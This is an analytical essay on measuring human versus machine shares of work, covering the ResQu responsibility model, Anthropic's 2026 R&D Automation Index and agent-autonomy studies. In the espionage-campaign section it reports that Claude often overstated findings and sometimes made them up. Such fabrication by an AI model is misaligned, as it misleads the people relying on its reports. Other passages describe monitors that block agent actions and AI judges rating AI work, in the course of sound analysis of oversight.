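Jamieson and Skraaning also report that several airlines gave their pilots a strict hierarchy of levels, then dropped it after some experience. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, which do not form a single order. This was the same difficulty as with systems A and B, and the airlines responded by letting pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation. They add that at a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

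Rating each function separately, as NASA did, avoids forcing such combinations into one hierarchy. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that researchers could use several hierarchies in this way, but they fear that this would only describe each case and give designers no general predictions.

A description of the individual case may be enough for writing requirements. One FLOAAT requirement in Hart's thesis has both the person and the computer perform a task, with the computer's result taking priority. A tester can check whether the finished spacecraft works that way without knowing whether the autonomy level predicts anything about workload or how far that level is from the next.

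## A decision aid rated by how much the person adds

A stage profile shows who is supposed to make a decision, but not whether that person affects it. Suppose a computer recommends which loans a bank should grant, and a clerk must approve each recommendation. The clerk formally holds the deciding stage, but if the clerk approves everything, the bank would grant the same loans without a clerk.

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a measure that gives this clerk a share of zero. The measure, described in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), is based on how uncertain the outcome remains for someone who already has all the automation's information. The person has added nothing if the computer's recommendation always reveals the outcome, and is entirely responsible for the outcome if the recommendation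 doesn't help predict it.

### Uncertainty as the denominator

The total in this measure is an amount of uncertainty, which information theory calls entropy. If an outcome X has several possible results, each with a probability p, its entropy is:

H(X) = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum covers all possible results, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0 because the result is certain. A decision that goes the same way 90 percent of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

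Conditional entropy, written H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. For the clerk who always follows the computer, the decision has no uncertainty left once the recommendation is known. The full ResQu ratio is:

human share = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken. Y₁ to Yₘ are the automation's measurements of the situation, Yₐ is its analysis of them (a probability for each possible state of the world), and Yₛ is the action it selects. These variables follow the four stages, with Z as the last. The model assumes that no other noise enters the system, so any uncertainty about Z that remains once the automation's variables are known must come from the person. The machine share is what is left after subtracting the person's share.

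With many decision aids, the computer only classifies something and the person then chooses what to do. The ratio becomes much simpler:

human share = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X)

Here X is the person's choice and Y is the computer's classification. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes an extreme case from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which an operator in an isolated room authorises a weapon to fire by pressing a button every time a light comes on. The operator has no information except the light and so has a share of zero, even though no weapon fires unless the button is pressed.

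### One inspector's job, two shares

A fuller example uses numbers from their 2019 experiments. A factory inspector accepts or rejects items, 40 percent of which are defective. Defective items tend to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlap, so the inspector cannot be sure. A classification system also checks each item and shows a red light if it finds a defect and a green light if not. The inspector gains one point for a correct decision, loses one for rejecting an intact item, and loses two for accepting a defective one.

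Detection sensitivity measures ability as the distance, in standard deviations, between the averages for defective and intact items. A weak detector has a sensitivity of 1 and is right 69 percent of the time, while an accurate one has a sensitivity of 2.3 and is right 87 percent of the time. The inspector and the alarm are assumed to use separate evidence.

An ideal inspector takes the light into account by changing how long an item must be before rejecting it. After a red light from an accurate alarm, a weak inspector should accept only an unusually short item. An accurate inspector with a weak alarm should change the limit much less. The model's equations then give these results:

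| | Weak inspector, accurate alarm | Accurate inspector, weak alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Items rejected after a red light | 98.1% | 64.4% |
| Items rejected after a green light | 1.3% | 23.2% |
| Items rejected overall | 42% | 42% |
| Entropy of the decision | 0.983 bits | 0.983 bits |
| Entropy left once the light is known | 0.116 bits | 0.854 bits |
| Human share | 12% | 87% |

In the first column, the light is red for 42.5 percent of items. The entropy of the inspector's decision is 0.136 bits after a red light and 0.101 bits after a green one. Weighting these by how often each light appears gives 0.116 bits, and 0.116 ÷ 0.983 is about 12 percent.

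The work is divided the same way in both columns. The alarm classifies every item, and the inspector makes every final decision and even rejects the same proportion of items. Someone who counted decisions would credit the inspector with 100 percent of them in both cases.

A share of 12 percent does not mean the inspector changes 12 percent of the outcomes. The weak inspector overrules the light on only about 1.6 percent of items, which raises accuracy from 87.5 to 87.8 percent. The accurate inspector overrules the weak alarm on about 29 percent of items, which raises accuracy from 69 percent for the alarm alone to about 89 percent.

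### How ninety students used the alarm

The 12 and 87 percent are predictions for an ideal inspector. Douer and Meyer tested real people by giving the task to 60 students at Tel Aviv University, most of them engineers. Each item was a rectangle on a screen with a red or green square above it. The lengths overlapped a lot for half of the students, which made those students weak inspectors, and less for the other half. Every student worked through 100 items with a weak alarm and 100 with an accurate one, and the first 50 with each alarm were mainly for practice.

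The researchers compared the theoretical share with a share measured from how the students used the light. They also asked the students to rate statements about their own contribution from 1 to 7, such as whether they could have done as well without the system.

A second experiment used 30 students, all weak inspectors, and two alarms with the higher sensitivity of 2.3. One alarm had a much lower threshold for showing red, as if its designers cared far more about missing a defect than the students did. It showed red about 80 percent of the time, and only about half of the items it flagged were defective. The experiment tested one of the model's less obvious predictions, that people should rely much less on such an alarm even though it distinguishes defective items from good ones just as well.

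| Experiment | Inspector | Alarm | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | Accurate | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | Weak | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Weak | Accurate, over-cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

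The model put the conditions in nearly the right order. Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the six theoretical shares and the six average measured ones, and of 0.94 between the measured shares and how much people felt they had contributed. They conclude that the model can both prescribe and predict behaviour.

However, the theoretical shares can be far from the measured ones even when the correlation is high. On a straight line through the six points, the measured share is about 37 percent when the theoretical share is zero, and it rises by only about 0.58 percentage points for each point of theoretical share. The model was furthest off in the two cases where a weak inspector had an accurate alarm with the same priorities. These cases matter most for the argument that a person "in the loop" may contribute almost nothing, but the students' measured share in them was nearly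 half.

Their influence made the results worse. The weak inspectors and the accurate alarm together reached a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the alarm alone, so the students would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to people overestimating their own ability, a tendency earlier research had also found. These students overruled the machine too often, which is a different danger from that of the clerk who approves everything.

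It is hard to say which danger is greater in the workplace. The students had 30 seconds for each item, their own evidence and immediate feedback, and the only penalty they could face for disagreeing with the alarm was to their score. A clerk with hundreds of files to approve before lunch might disagree much less often.

The students' impressions of their contribution followed the same pattern as their measured shares. Douer and Meyer's statistical analysis suggests that these impressions depended more on how good the alarm seemed than on how much the students had contributed. In the second experiment, the students rated the over-cautious alarm's ability at 3.6 out of 7 and the other alarm's at 5.9, although both had the same sensitivity.

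Felt contribution may also differ from felt responsibility. None of the three statements used to measure felt contribution contained the word "responsible". A separate statement said that a human aided by the system remained responsible for the classification. Weak inspectors who had used the accurate alarm gave that statement an average of 4.3, compared with 2.5 for their own contribution. Douer and Meyer put both sets of ratings on a common scale before comparing them and found a similar pattern. The gap in the original ratings may come from the wording, or people may think that someone can contribute little and still be responsible.

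### Authority on paper and in use

A system's level of automation can be a misleading guide to how much the person contributes. A pilot who keeps second-guessing or overriding a highly automated system may take back much of what the designers had given to the machine, and so contribute more than the level suggests. A pilot may also contribute less than the level suggests when a less automated system issues an alert that only suggests a manoeuvre, because a pilot who is too busy or poorly informed to check the suggestion may simply carry it out.

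Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014), in *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, build on a review of problems like these to develop metrics for eight issues, including workload, interruptions by the automation and mismatches between responsibility and authority. In such a mismatch, the automation has the authority to carry out a function but a person remains accountable for the result. Analysts can obtain the metrics from simulations or real operations, and the researchers demonstrated them on a simulated airliner's descent. They warn that improving one metric may worsen another, so analysts have to look at all of them together. This approach is more cautious than reducing an allocation to one percentage.

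Mismatches also create work, because an accountable pilot has to keep checking what the automation does. In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson compares four ways of dividing work on a flight deck, from highly automated to mostly manual, and counts this extra monitoring separately from other monitoring. ResQu counts it only if it affects the outcome. A pilot who watches a reliable autopilot for an hour without needing to intervene has a share of zero for that hour, even if the watching was tiring.

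### What the ratio counts as a contribution

The measured share counts any human influence that the automation's information does not predict, whether or not it is useful. If an inspector ignores the light and tosses a coin, the light does not help predict the decision, and the human share is 100 percent. If an inspector always does the opposite of what the light indicates, the light predicts every decision and the human share is zero, even though the inspector reverses every classification. A rational inspector with a good alarm would do neither, so these cases do not arise in the theoretical share. An analyst who calculates shares from real behaviour should also check how often the decisions are right.

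The ratio measures what the person adds to the machine, so it can be zero even when the person could do the job alone. Suppose the inspector and the alarm are both perfect. They always agree, so the light reveals every decision and the inspector's share is zero. Yet the results would be the same without the light, just as they would be without the inspector. An analyst who measured what the machine adds to the person would get zero for the machine.

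This helps explain why equal ability does not produce equal shares. In the experiment's settings, the human share is 69 percent when the person and the alarm are both weak detectors, and 47 percent when both are accurate. Douer and Meyer explain that a weak alarm provides little information, so the person relies on it less. But two accurate detectors also agree more often, and in the ratio that agreement counts toward the automation's share.

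Entropy also doesn't reflect the stakes. Suppose a computer recommends going ahead in 500 cases and stopping in 500 others, and a supervisor follows every recommendation except one. The supervisor's share is about 1 percent, whether the one veto saved a few minutes or prevented an explosion. In the theoretical model, costs and benefits affect when people should overrule the machine, but not how much each decision counts.

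### Known odds in a stable factory

To calculate the share, an analyst needs the probability of every combination of machine output and human choice. For the inspector there are only four: reject after red, accept after red, reject after green and accept after green. A log that recorded both the light and the decision would be enough to estimate them. (The simplified formula as printed in the 2019 paper contains a slip. The conditional entropy is the joint entropy of X and Y minus the entropy of Y, not minus the entropy of X.)

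Estimating these probabilities from past records works only if the probabilities stay constant. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that learning and fatigue break this assumption, and suggest recalculating the share at intervals to see whether it settles. A change in the surroundings can matter just as much. If only 5 percent of the factory's items were defective instead of 40 percent, most red lights would be false alarms. Under the model's equations, the weak inspector's theoretical share would then rise from 12 to about 55 percent, even with the same inspector and the same accurate alarm. This assumes that nobody adjusted the alarm's threshold and that the inspector knew the new defect rate.

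Predicting the theoretical share before anyone has used the system also requires assuming that the person knows how good the alarm is and combines its light with their own evidence in the best possible way. The general ratio does not need these assumptions. Where the exact abilities of the person and the automation are unknown, Douer and Meyer suggest that the ratio between those abilities may be enough for a rough answer. In their example of an autonomous weapon, the human share falls below 20 percent when the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, as long as both have the same priorities.

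An operator who sees only a processed version of the machine's own data has less to add than one with an independent view of the target. Giving the operator a second camera feed could therefore raise the human share without changing anyone's authority.

The model also leaves out time. Weapons designers distinguish a human in the loop, who must approve each attack, from one on the loop, who can stop an attack that would otherwise go ahead. These correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Douer and Meyer show that the two can have the same human share, because the same person has the same information and final say in both. This is a useful correction to a scale that ranks them differently. But an operator with only two seconds to respond may not do so in time, which would prevent the attack in the first design and allow it in the second. The model therefore needs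 a time limit before anyone can use it to treat the two as equivalent.

Applications beyond such simple tasks are still limited. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) demonstrates the model on simple automation with one type of failure and presents the result as a proof of concept.

### Contribution and blame

One objection to calling the human share "responsibility" is that a person can be responsible for an outcome they did little to cause. A lifeguard who never looks at the water has no effect on whether swimmers drown, and people would blame the lifeguard for that. A clerk who approves loans without opening the files has a measured share of zero, which could be evidence of negligence.

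Douer and Meyer address part of this objection by separating causal responsibility, which they measure, from a person's assigned duties and from legal and moral responsibility. They argue that causal contribution is a basic condition for blame in psychology and an important factor in law. In their view, measuring it can therefore reveal when an organisation holds someone accountable for outcomes they could hardly affect. They also say they do not recommend any particular way of involving people.

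Comparing the theoretical and measured shares would answer more of the objection. If a clerk had a share of zero where a competent one could have had 60 percent, the clerk may have neglected the job. If even an ideal clerk could have had only 2 percent, whoever designed the job is more likely to be at fault. The comparison still leaves out what the clerk promised to do, what the law required and how serious the harm was.

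Douer and Meyer argue that simply demanding a human in the loop may be "misleading and futile". One of their examples is Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain important decisions based solely on automated processing. An institution might respond by adding an employee who mostly follows the computer. Their model gives good reason to ask what that employee can find out and change. But a low average share does not show that the employee is useless, since a few vetoes may prevent most of the harm.

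Studies suggest that the public does not assign blame simply by causal contribution. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash. Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who’s to Blame?* reports three studies with 628 people in total, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Blame depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine. The two findings are compatible if people think that drivers have a duty to supervise the car even when they cannot do it well.

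The average share is also a poor guide to responsibility for a single accident. Douer and Meyer therefore developed three measures for past events, two of which apply to a single interaction, in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023). In their original paper, they discussed an older approach by Chockler and Halpern, which calculates an agent's responsibility as 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the agent's action to decide the outcome.

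If a reviewer's veto would have stopped a harmful action, N is zero and responsibility is complete. This figure depends on what the reviewer could have changed on that occasion. ResQu might give the same reviewer an average share close to zero, because that share measures how much the reviewer usually changes, and reviewers in that position almost always approve.

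## AI agents rated by their share of the work

AI companies have begun to publish figures for how much of their own staff's work AI does. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Three months earlier it had announced that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its main codebase in May. Both figures can be right, because leading research and development is a different measure from writing code.

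### How Anthropic built its index

The 26 percent comes from what Anthropic calls its R&D Automation Index. The scale behind it is the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Epoch's researchers listed over sixty tasks in the work of an AI company, in six categories, and rated each from 0 to 5 on how far they thought current AI automates it. Envisioning notes that they regard this first version as provisional. Anthropic applied the same levels to its own work. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* give the main definitions, which in outline are:

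| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, without AI |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large chunks under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from start to finish, from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution and deploys it, with no person involved |

The method, as set out in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), had four steps:

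1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task, 378 of which are the most detailed categories.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, assigned the automation levels.

The index combines two kinds of rating that earlier models kept separate. Each kind of task gets a rank, and the index is the percentage of work at or above a given rank. Unlike an average of NASA's levels, it doesn't require the steps between ranks to be equal.

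The percentage depends on which rank the analyst picks. In August, none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5, 26 percent was at AL4, and over 90 percent was at AL3 or above. If autonomy means operating without human involvement, Claude's share of autonomous work was zero. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude leads 26 percent of the work and also collaborates on about 90 percent. But the 90 percent includes the 26, so only about 65 percent is at the "collaborates" level.

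Even when Claude leads, people still have to notice the problem, decide that it is worth solving, write the prompt and supervise the work. The level does not show how much the supervision matters, since a task could be rated AL4 whether the supervisor is careful or, like the clerk with the loans, approves every result unread.

Nor does 26 percent mean that Claude does 26 percent of the work. Suppose that it does 80 percent of each task it leads, half of each task on which it collaborates, and nothing else. With 26 percent of the work at AL4 and 65 percent at AL3, its overall share is:

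0.26 × 80 + 0.65 × 50 = about 53 percent

If the two proportions are 60 and 30 percent instead, the result is about 35 percent. Either pair of proportions fits the definitions, since "most" and "large chunks" don't specify percentages.

### Which tasks count, and for how much

Raj and Mint both describe the 26 percent as a share of "work" without explaining how much each category counts. An invented company with three categories shows why this matters:

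| Category | Tasks in a month | Hours a person would need for each | Does the AI lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a failing test | 600 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Write an evaluation script | 300 | 2 | No |
| Choose the settings for a training run | 100 | 15 | No |

The AI leads one in three categories (33 percent) and 600 of the 1,000 tasks (60 percent). Those tasks account for 300 of the 2,400 hours (12.5 percent). Weighting the tasks by their effect on the finished model might give an even lower figure.

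The share also depends on how finely the list divides the work, as it did with Hancock's targeting task. Anthropic's 378 categories are much finer than Epoch's sixty or so tasks, so Epoch's list could give a different share for the same company.

The sample also comes from a single month. If Anthropic rated its February work against the July list, it left out anything that staff did in February but had stopped doing by July, and included tasks that may have existed only because AI made them easy. Price indexes have the same problem, because they have to follow a fixed basket of goods while people change what they buy.

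The increase from under 1 to 26 percent is hard to convert into a rate of improvement, because a category adds its full weight to the index when it moves from AL3 to AL4, even if Claude improved only slightly. Many categories could have been just below AL4 in February. Claude could also improve a great deal within AL3 without changing the index. Anyone who extrapolates the increase to predict when the index will reach 100 percent is assuming that the remaining work is as close to the AL4 boundary as the first 26 percent was.

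Some human work may also be missing from the records. Inc. Russia reports that, in an Anthropic study of its own workforce, time spent in meetings rose 20 percent per employee over a year, and staff repeatedly said that agreeing on things in person was necessary. Work records and Slack messages are a good source for tasks that leave a written trace, but a worse one for an argument in a meeting about which experiment should get the computers.

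No later value seems to have replaced the August figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) still cited it in mid-October.

### Eighty percent of the code

The code figure appeared in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on how much AI was speeding up its own development. It is a share of merged code, so it leaves out most of what researchers do before and after writing a program. But the two figures can differ even for programming alone.

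Suppose a team completes 20 programming jobs of equal size in a month. Claude writes all the code in 16 of them. In 5 of those it works from a short description of what the team wants, and in the other 11 an engineer directs it step by step. People write the code for the remaining 4 jobs.

| Measure | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | 16 ÷ 20 | 80% |
| Jobs that Claude leads | 5 ÷ 20 | 25% |

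The 11 closely directed jobs account for the whole difference, because they count fully towards the share of code but not at all towards the share that Claude leads.

The two figures also come from different months, May for the code figure and August for the index. The index rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, so it was probably below 26 percent in May. The gap between the two measures in May was therefore probably wider than the gap between the headline figures.

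Google put AI's share of its new code at 75 percent in April 2026. These figures don't support a ranking of the two companies, because Google's is a share of new code and the other is a share of merged code. The result could also change with whether a company counts lines, characters or whole changes, and it depends on how the company credits a line that an AI wrote and an engineer then edited.

Even reports of a single company's figure can conflict. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder covered the same June essay, but The Decoder's headline put the share at over 90 percent. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reported that by November Anthropic was giving 90 percent as its current figure. A reader who started from The Decoder's headline would conclude that the share had not changed since June.

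A high share of code also implies less about productivity than it seems to. When AI writes the code, other work sets the pace, and The Next Web reports that at Anthropic the constraint had become people reviewing what Claude wrote. Anthropic described this as a case of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

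Here *p* is the fraction of the original time that the part took, and *s* is how many times faster that part has become. If writing code used to take 40 percent of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6 times faster. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would go only about 1.7 times faster.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a similar guess that engineers' productivity would rise by less than a factor of two even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, partly because AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort. Such code increases the AI's share without reducing people's work. If a team writes 1,000 lines by hand and an AI adds 4,000 lines of tests that nobody would otherwise have written, the AI's share is 80 percent, but the people do as much work as before.

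People may be doing more, because someone has to check the tests. Inc. Russia reports that in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, 20 percent said their work had shifted from doing tasks themselves to managing several copies of Claude. One engineer compared it to looking after children who all want attention at once. In its study, Anthropic identified human attention and judgement as the limit on productivity. It acknowledged that more code does not guarantee better code, but had found no sign that quality was falling.

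### An espionage campaign at 80 to 90 percent

One of the best-known estimates of an AI agent's share of the work comes from *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025. The report describes an operation that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that the attackers used its AI to do 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

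These two figures can't come from the same count. If five decisions made up the 10 to 20 percent of the work done by people, the whole campaign would have had only 25 to 50 actions. Anthropic described thousands of requests, and five decisions among 5,000 requests would make the AI's share 99.9 percent. So either people did much more than make those decisions, or the 80 to 90 percent is an estimate of something like effort, in which a decision counts for far more than a request.

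The second reading is more useful because it at least accounts for differences in the size of the actions. But it also makes the figure a judgement that nobody can reproduce without knowing the weights.

Anthropic's view of the campaign was also incomplete, which probably raised its estimate of the AI's share. It could examine what the attackers did with Claude but not what they did elsewhere, so its records would not include hours that people spent choosing targets, discussing the results or working with other software. Anthropic reported that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its results. This checking added to the human work, and some of it probably happened where Anthropic couldn't see it.

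Outside specialists soon doubted the figure. Dan Goodin collected several of their objections in the Ars Technica article *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Some found it hard to believe that attackers were getting so much more out of these models than everyone else could. They also noted that the attackers breached only a few of about 30 targets. Others complained that the report lacked the technical details that security teams normally publish so that others can check their claims. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had first described thousands of requests per second, to say that there were thousands of requests, often several per second.

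These objections don't refute the estimate. The low success rate is weak evidence about who did the work, because an attack can be mostly automated and still usually fail. The lack of checkable detail is the better objection. Readers can reasonably accept that the AI did a large part of the work inside Anthropic's systems, but the exact range deserves little weight.

### What the usage logs measure

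Anthropic has also studied how its customers share work with Claude. An early attempt sorted their use into augmentation, in which the AI works with a person, and automation, in which it does the task directly. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that 57 percent of use was augmentation and 43 percent was automation. Jack Clark, an Anthropic founder, said the distinctions between handing over a task completely and "batting the ball back and forth" were subtle.

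*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) examined how agents behaved in millions of interactions, some with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and others with agents that outside developers had built on its models. For Claude Code, the study measured how long the agent worked before stopping, how often users let it act without approving each step, and how often they interrupted it.

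| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Typical run before stopping | About 45 seconds |
| Length that only one run in a thousand exceeded | Rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes in about three months |
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% for new users, over 40% for experienced ones |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |

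The first two rows describe the same agent, and a reader who saw only one would get the wrong impression. The rise in the longest runs indicates what some users will trust the agent to do, but it is very weak evidence about ordinary use.

Run length resembles the neglect time that Olsen and Goodrich measured for robots, but it has no threshold for acceptable work, so an agent that spends 45 minutes on a mistake has a long run. Run length also falls when a faster model does the same job in half the time, even though that model needs no more help than its predecessor.

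The last two rows give opposite results if each is read as a rating of autonomy. The agent is about twice as autonomous with experienced users when rated by automatic approval, but slightly less autonomous when rated by interruptions, since the share of turns without one falls from 95 to 91 percent. The researchers attribute this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step. That seems plausible, because a new user who approves actions one at a time can refuse the next one and so has little need to interrupt.

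The agent's own questions also make interventions harder to count. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Counting these pauses as interventions would lower an agent's rating for being cautious, as it would with the robotaxis.

For the outside developers' agents, the researchers examined nearly a million tool calls, in which an agent uses other software, for example to search a file or send a message. Claude classified the calls from their text. The researchers estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of them and that only 0.8 percent did something irreversible. The estimate of irreversible actions is useful because an agent's share of actions would count reading a file the same as deleting it.

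Anthropic's figures for its own agents show how high the autonomous share of actions can be. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automatic monitor checks their actions before they take effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed. If every decision that went ahead counted as autonomous, the agents' share would be 99.998 percent, although Claude scored 26 on the index in the same month. Small actions inflate the share, as they do in a grid's logs. The monitor is software, so even the blocked decisions involved no person at that point. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only about 50 of them reach people as high-priority cases.

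OpenAI counted whole tasks. In its September 2026 figures, reported by Help Net Security in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks. This looks like much less autonomy than 99.998 percent partly because the unit is much larger. If a person spends five minutes correcting an agent during a six-hour task, the agent works alone 98.6 percent of the time, but the task still counts as one that needed help.

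Counting only successful tasks also changes the denominator. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 40 alone, completes 45 with help and fails at 15. People helped with 45 of the 85 successes, or 53 percent, so the agent completed 47 percent of the successful tasks alone. It completed only 40 percent of all attempted tasks alone, and a manager deciding whether to leave it running overnight needs this lower figure.

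Task length probably affects the result as well. In its *Economic Research*, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. A company could therefore raise its agents' share of unaided successes by giving them shorter tasks.

### Developers rating their own systems

Most of these figures come from the company that sells the system. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

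A company's preferred result is not always easy to guess. Anthropic published its index while preparing to sell shares to the public, when a high figure might have attracted investors. It was also calling for the industry to slow down, and a high figure supports that call. But a high figure could also bring closer regulation and require the company to take more precautions under its own safety policy.

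The ratings may also be unreliable because Claude is rating Claude's work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The judge might credit the AI with ideas that came from a person, or mistake a tidy written record for a task that went smoothly. It might also underrate Claude. Using a separate model as the judge keeps the first one from grading its own report, but two versions of Claude may share blind spots. People could rate a random sample of the categories without seeing the judge's answers, and Anthropic could then publish how often their ratings matched the judge's.

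Human ratings would need checking too, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample of only 16 people, the framing of the questions and earlier research on the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys.

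Later reports of productivity have the same weakness. Anthropic staff reported that a model called Mythos made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated, with low confidence, that the model actually sped up their work by a factor of about 1.55. It also suggested that well-informed employees who had thought about the question in detail would give a figure closer to 1.5 than 4.

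METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Over roughly the past year, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the first concerns individuals and the second concerns the company's progress, which also depends on computing power and on work that AI doesn't speed up. But the gap is a good reason not to use employees' estimates in place of measurements.

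The investigation is also the best outside check on what "leads" might mean. METR found that people remained in control of the research and that much of the acceleration came from using AI as a research assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR's conclusion as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If so, Claude probably leads a smaller share of the most important work than the 26 percent it leads overall.

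Readers can check only part of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help competitors move faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

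One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy measures pace rather than share of the work. It is met when AI-assisted research doubles the speed at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met on 10 November, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed its early-warning threshold.

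No particular value of the index corresponds to a doubling of pace. Progress could speed up a great deal if Claude led only a tenth of the work but that tenth had been the bottleneck, and it might hardly speed up at all if Claude led nine-tenths but every result then waited a week for review.

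## Why a larger share is not the same as more agency

A washing machine can run its whole cycle unaided, so its machine share for that job is close to 100 percent. A robot vacuum and a driverless car may do as large a share of their jobs, yet few people would call all three equally autonomous. Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues (2018), in *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design*, use these machines to argue that independence from people is only part of what "autonomous" means. They call the washing machine automatic rather than autonomous because its task is so simple.

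### A share multiplied by complexity

Their measure keeps a share and multiplies it by a second factor:

autonomy = I × (1 − e^(−C ÷ λ))

*I* is independence, the fraction of interactions in a task that the system initiates. *C* is the task's complexity, roughly the number of ways to carry it out. *λ* is a benchmark for the most complex task current technology can handle. The part in brackets is zero for a task with no choices and approaches one as complexity grows, so no system can score 100 percent.

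Beernaert and colleagues do not calculate scores for the three machines. With invented values for complexity, and λ set to 1, the results could look like this:

| Machine | Independence | Complexity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | 95% | 0.2 | 17% |
| Robot vacuum | 95% | 1 | 60% |
| Driverless car | 95% | 4 | 93% |

The order now matches what most people would expect, but it comes entirely from the complexity column. Beernaert and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to fill in that column, and they assign the values by judgement. Their definition of complexity also leaves out uncertainty in the surroundings.

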